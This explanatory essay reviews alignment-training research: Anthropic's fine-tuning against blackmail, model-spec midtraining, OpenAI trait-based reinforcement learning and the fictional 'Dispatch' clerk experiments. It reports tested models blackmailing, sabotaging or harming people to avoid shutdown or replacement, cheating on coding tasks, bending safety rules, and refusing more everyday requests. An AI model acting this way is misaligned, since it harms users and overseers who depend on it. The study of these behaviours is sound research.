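A tie-breaker works only while there is a tie. If one example shows the cheapest crew winning against the charter's choice, so that the first must score 1 and the second 0, the only solution is p = 1 and c = 0, however salient the charter is. (A real network may not fit a rare example exactly.)

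A principle could also give the learner a concept such as "valid consent", which turns a conjunction of several features into a main effect. A few examples showing that the concept matters could then settle every case it covers, including cases not demonstrated.

These explanations predict different results. If a principle only breaks ties, its influence should largely disappear once a few examples favour a rival rule. If it supplies a concept, a model given examples of some parts of the principle should also follow the rest.

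### Refusals with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, then fine-tuned copies of the model on several sets of conversations.

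| Training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misaligned behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The model behaves well in every example in the table, so something other than the action must explain the drop from 15 to 3 per cent. The researchers produced the reasoning by instructing the model to think about its role and to act openly within established rules, then removed the instruction before training. Unlike a bare refusal, a reason shows which feature of a case mattered. But the instruction may also have improved the answers in other ways.

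The advice data differs more from the tests because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader alignment assessment than the models trained on scenarios like the tests.

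The advice format was not enough by itself. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of tests.

The transfer from advising to acting fits either explanation. The reasons may have broken the tie between "avoid dishonest means" and "refuse this particular kind of bait" in favour of the first. Or they may have linked the answers to a concept the model already had, such as betraying someone's trust for a good cause.

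### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories did not target the test scenarios. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. But models sometimes gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think, so they had not fully adopted the character they had read about.

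Another improvement did not involve teaching principles. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, which Kutasov and colleagues believe is largely why it misbehaved as an agent. They added tool definitions and more complex system prompts to some of the conversations but left the users' requests unchanged. Models trained on the mixture improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

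In the original data, safety lessons always appeared without tools, so the data did not show whether the lessons also applied when tools were present. The unused tools supplied the missing combination of safety lessons and tools, much as a coverage design would.

### Identical examples, different values

The clearest evidence for tie-breaking comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). Midtraining takes place between pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and fine-tuning. The paper's version trains the model on documents that discuss the principles it should follow.

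The researchers midtrained two copies of the small open model Llama 3.1-8B on different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

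Each value is a single feature, and the cheese examples could not separate them. The documents may have changed what the models learned from the examples, or they may simply have made the models more pro-American or more concerned about price. If the documents changed the lesson, the two stages of training should interact. Let T be how strongly a model shows the value. The interaction is

T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

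which is a two-way term in 0/1 coding, with the stages of training as the features.

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) estimated this interaction for both values in six models. Of the 12 estimates, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the estimate was +0.160 for pro-American values but −0.040 for affordability. Three models were more pro-American after training on the documents without the cheese examples than after training on both. Tie-breaking therefore seems real but unreliable, at least in small models, though each estimate comes from a single training run.

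Li and colleagues also tested midtraining in a setting where agents could harm people to avoid being replaced. The midtraining documents discussed self-preservation and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, but in the tests the model managed a company's email and discovered that it might be replaced.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
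| No added training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Much of the advantage of midtraining was efficiency. Midtrained models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach similar results, and Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining when given enough examples of written reasoning.

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases with rules alone, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. Explanations may help a model judge combinations of conditions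 that no subrule covers, but the tests cannot confirm this because they did not vary how many conditions a case involved.

### From health to everything else

Training can also teach principles through the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report an experiment at OpenAI in which 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning used realistic conversations and rewarded the model for showing 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations from outside the training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly worse on three.

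In a stricter test, the added conversations all concerned health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The gains depended on what the researchers rewarded. With the full set of conversations, seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly when they rewarded the traits, but none did when they rewarded general helpfulness.

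The model seems to have learned a main effect, "behave well", instead of the conjunction "behave well when the subject is health". Low-degree bias predicts this if nothing in the other 95 per cent of training contradicts the main effect. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, by contrast, harmless examples contradicted the bad behaviour outside certain contexts.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that aligned behaviour may be "relatively low-dimensional", meaning that a few underlying tendencies affect results on many evaluations. Across OpenAI's models, a single component explained 28.2 per cent of the variance in alignment scores, compared with 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. This is evidence of a shared tendency, but it leaves most of the variance unexplained.

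A main effect can also generalize too broadly. The model trained on all 15 traits refused 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 per cent. Refusals do not explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only questions both models answered. But the increase illustrates that a general tendency toward caution does not specify its exceptions.

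### Dispatch: 164 examples against 190 million tokens

Baines and colleagues designed a harder test of midtraining. In their fictional world, called Dispatch, an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can minimise cost or follow a charter that never mentions cost. The charter has seven clauses that can decide the choice:

- To qualify, a crew must have enough skill, have completed fewer than three runs that week and hold any specialty the voyage requires.
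- Among qualified crews, the voyage goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. The clerk breaks ties by the longest wait since the last assignment, then by the most deferrals that quarter, and finally by the lowest registry rank.

The researchers midtrained models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments. In the ambiguous version, the charter and profit always favoured the same crew. In other versions, 164 of the examples (2 per cent) showed the clerk choosing between the charter and profit.

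The table shows how often each model later followed the charter when it conflicted with profit. "Documents" means documents about the charter, and all the other fine-tuning examples were ambiguous.

| Training | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, all examples ambiguous | 22% | 43% | 37% |
| Documents, all examples ambiguous | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| No documents, 164 examples favour the charter | 65% | 85% | 77% |
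| Documents, 164 examples favour the charter | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| Documents, 164 examples favour profit | 9% | 5% | 13% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents strongly influenced which principle the model followed. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after training on 190 million tokens about it. When 164 examples favoured profit, that fell to 13 per cent, and a model trained on a billion tokens reached only 17 per cent. The reverse experiment showed a similar but weaker effect. A copy of GLM-4.5-Air midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time, but only 46 per cent when 164 examples favoured the charter.

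We would expect this if the documents act as a tie-breaker, because "choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 examples, while "follow the charter" fits only 8,028. The documents still had some effect, since GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter only 5 per cent of the time when it had seen neither the documents nor any examples favouring the charter. But they multiplied the odds of following the charter by about 15 when the examples were ambiguous, and by only about three when 164 examples favoured profit.

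The same sensitivity can help developers, as it did in CoinRun. Without any documents, 164 examples that favoured the charter worked as well as the documents in Gemma 3 12B and better in Gemma 3 27B.

The change in values did not show in conversation. The GLM-4.5-Air models trained with and without the 164 profit examples knew the charter about equally well and expressed similar preferences for rules over profit, but they assigned crews differently. The model trained with the profit examples also followed the charter less often as doing so became more expensive, while the other model's choices hardly depended on price. A model can therefore have a concept and speak well of it while giving it little weight in its decisions.

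Midtraining gave more protection in another of the paper's experiments. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' work on agents, but replaced some of the good fine-tuning answers with answers that contradicted the specification. When 2 per cent of the answers contradicted it, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 31 per cent of tests with midtraining and 65 per cent without it. The result may differ from Dispatch because the other 98 per cent of answers opposed the bad behaviour, whereas the corresponding answers in Dispatch fitted the profit rule perfectly.

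### Clauses that no example demonstrated

Dispatch also tests whether a model can learn a concept from a principle when no example demonstrates it. Every fine-tuning example followed the charter, even when choosing another crew would have been more profitable, but neither the weekly limit nor the deferral rule ever decided the answer. The documents still described both clauses.

| Model | Midtraining | Demonstrated clauses followed | Undemonstrated clauses followed |
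|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated text | nearly always | 19% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | nearly always | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Unrelated text | nearly always | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | nearly always | 37% |

Some of the charter's content evidently carried over, but the models did not treat it as one concept. They saw examples of five of its seven clauses and followed those five about 98 per cent of the time. If they had learned "what the charter requires" as a single feature, they would have followed the other two about as often. Midtraining closed about 43 per cent of the gap to that rate in GLM-4.5-Air and 15 per cent in Gemma 3 27B.

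Even this gain came partly from examples in the documents. About half of the charter documents worked through a particular assignment. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of the two undemonstrated clauses with general descriptions of the same total length, the gain shrank. They say it was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma 3 27B, which could mean either the share lost or the share kept. In a separate experiment, they removed the worked examples of every clause. Gemma 3 12B then followed the charter 37 per cent of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, compared with 65 per cent with worked examples and 22 per cent with no charter documents.

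The general descriptions also included some examples. One memo names two crews with equal records and explains that the crew with three deferrals goes ahead of the crew with one. The experiment therefore compares detailed examples with brief ones, and a purely abstract principle might do worse.

In another fictional setting, fine-tuning made models less likely to use the rules it left out. Baines and colleagues midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language, then fine-tuned them on programs that used four of its unusual rules but not four others. The table shows how often the models used the omitted rules on problems designed to require them.

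| Fine-tuning examples | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 59.6% | 74.6% |
| 256 | 25.2% | 59.2% | 67.8% |
| 1,024 | 9.2% | 24.2% | 49.6% |

The models may have inferred a rule from what the training programs left out. If no training program writes AND in capitals, the programs fit "never write AND in capitals" as well as they fit the intended rule. A developer who demonstrates only part of a principle may therefore teach a model to ignore the rest. The models still solved more of the programming problems overall because they worked around the rules they did not use, so their success could have hidden their failure to use those rules.

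### When rewards replace demonstrations

Midtraining had less influence when Baines and colleagues replaced demonstrations with reinforcement learning. They used Gemma 4 26B, and the charter and profit again favoured the same choice in every training case. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model midtrained on charter documents followed the charter 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a model without them. (The paper's main text gives the gain as 34 per cent.) After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 per cent, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

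When the model could reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers do not know whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Reinforcement learning may have favoured profit because comparing prices is easier than applying seven clauses, much as running right was easier than finding a coin.

This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that constitutional training persisted through reinforcement learning. But Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it supported the principles, whereas the rewards in Dispatch favoured neither the charter nor profit. Baines and colleagues also used a much simpler training process than a leading company would, and in most cases trained only one model per condition. Anthropic tested its own methods on its own models, with data that outsiders cannot inspect.

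### An experiment that varies interaction order

None of these studies varies the number of conditions in a rule while keeping everything else the same. The two undemonstrated clauses in Dispatch come closest. The weekly limit can disqualify a crew by itself, while the deferral rule matters only after ties on two other features, which makes it at least a three-way interaction. But the clauses differ in too many other ways for comparing them to show the effect of interaction order.

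A direct test could use a fictional world like Dispatch with ten exceptions to its ordinary rules, two at each order from one to five. In each pair, one exception would have a name, such as "a stranded crew" for a crew that meets four particular conditions, and the other would appear only as a list of conditions. A second set of documents would swap which exceptions had names, so that differences between the exceptions would cancel out. Each exception would get the same amount of text.

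Fine-tuning would demonstrate the ordinary rules in every situation except those where an exception applied. The researchers would test every setting of each exception's conditions, for a total of 62 settings with one exception of each order (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). Settings that nearly meet the conditions would help identify a model that makes an exception for any crew in difficulty, and so gets the stranded crew right for the wrong reason. The researchers would give some models unrelated text and others the exceptions, with or without the reasons for them.

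If principles mainly break ties, the documents should help little with an undemonstrated exception, and even less with one of higher order, because low-degree bias disfavours the term each exception needs. If principles supply concepts, a named exception with five conditions should be almost as easy to learn as one with a single condition, while unnamed exceptions should become harder with each added condition. Adding a few examples that contradict each exception would also show whether named exceptions are harder to unlearn than unnamed ones.
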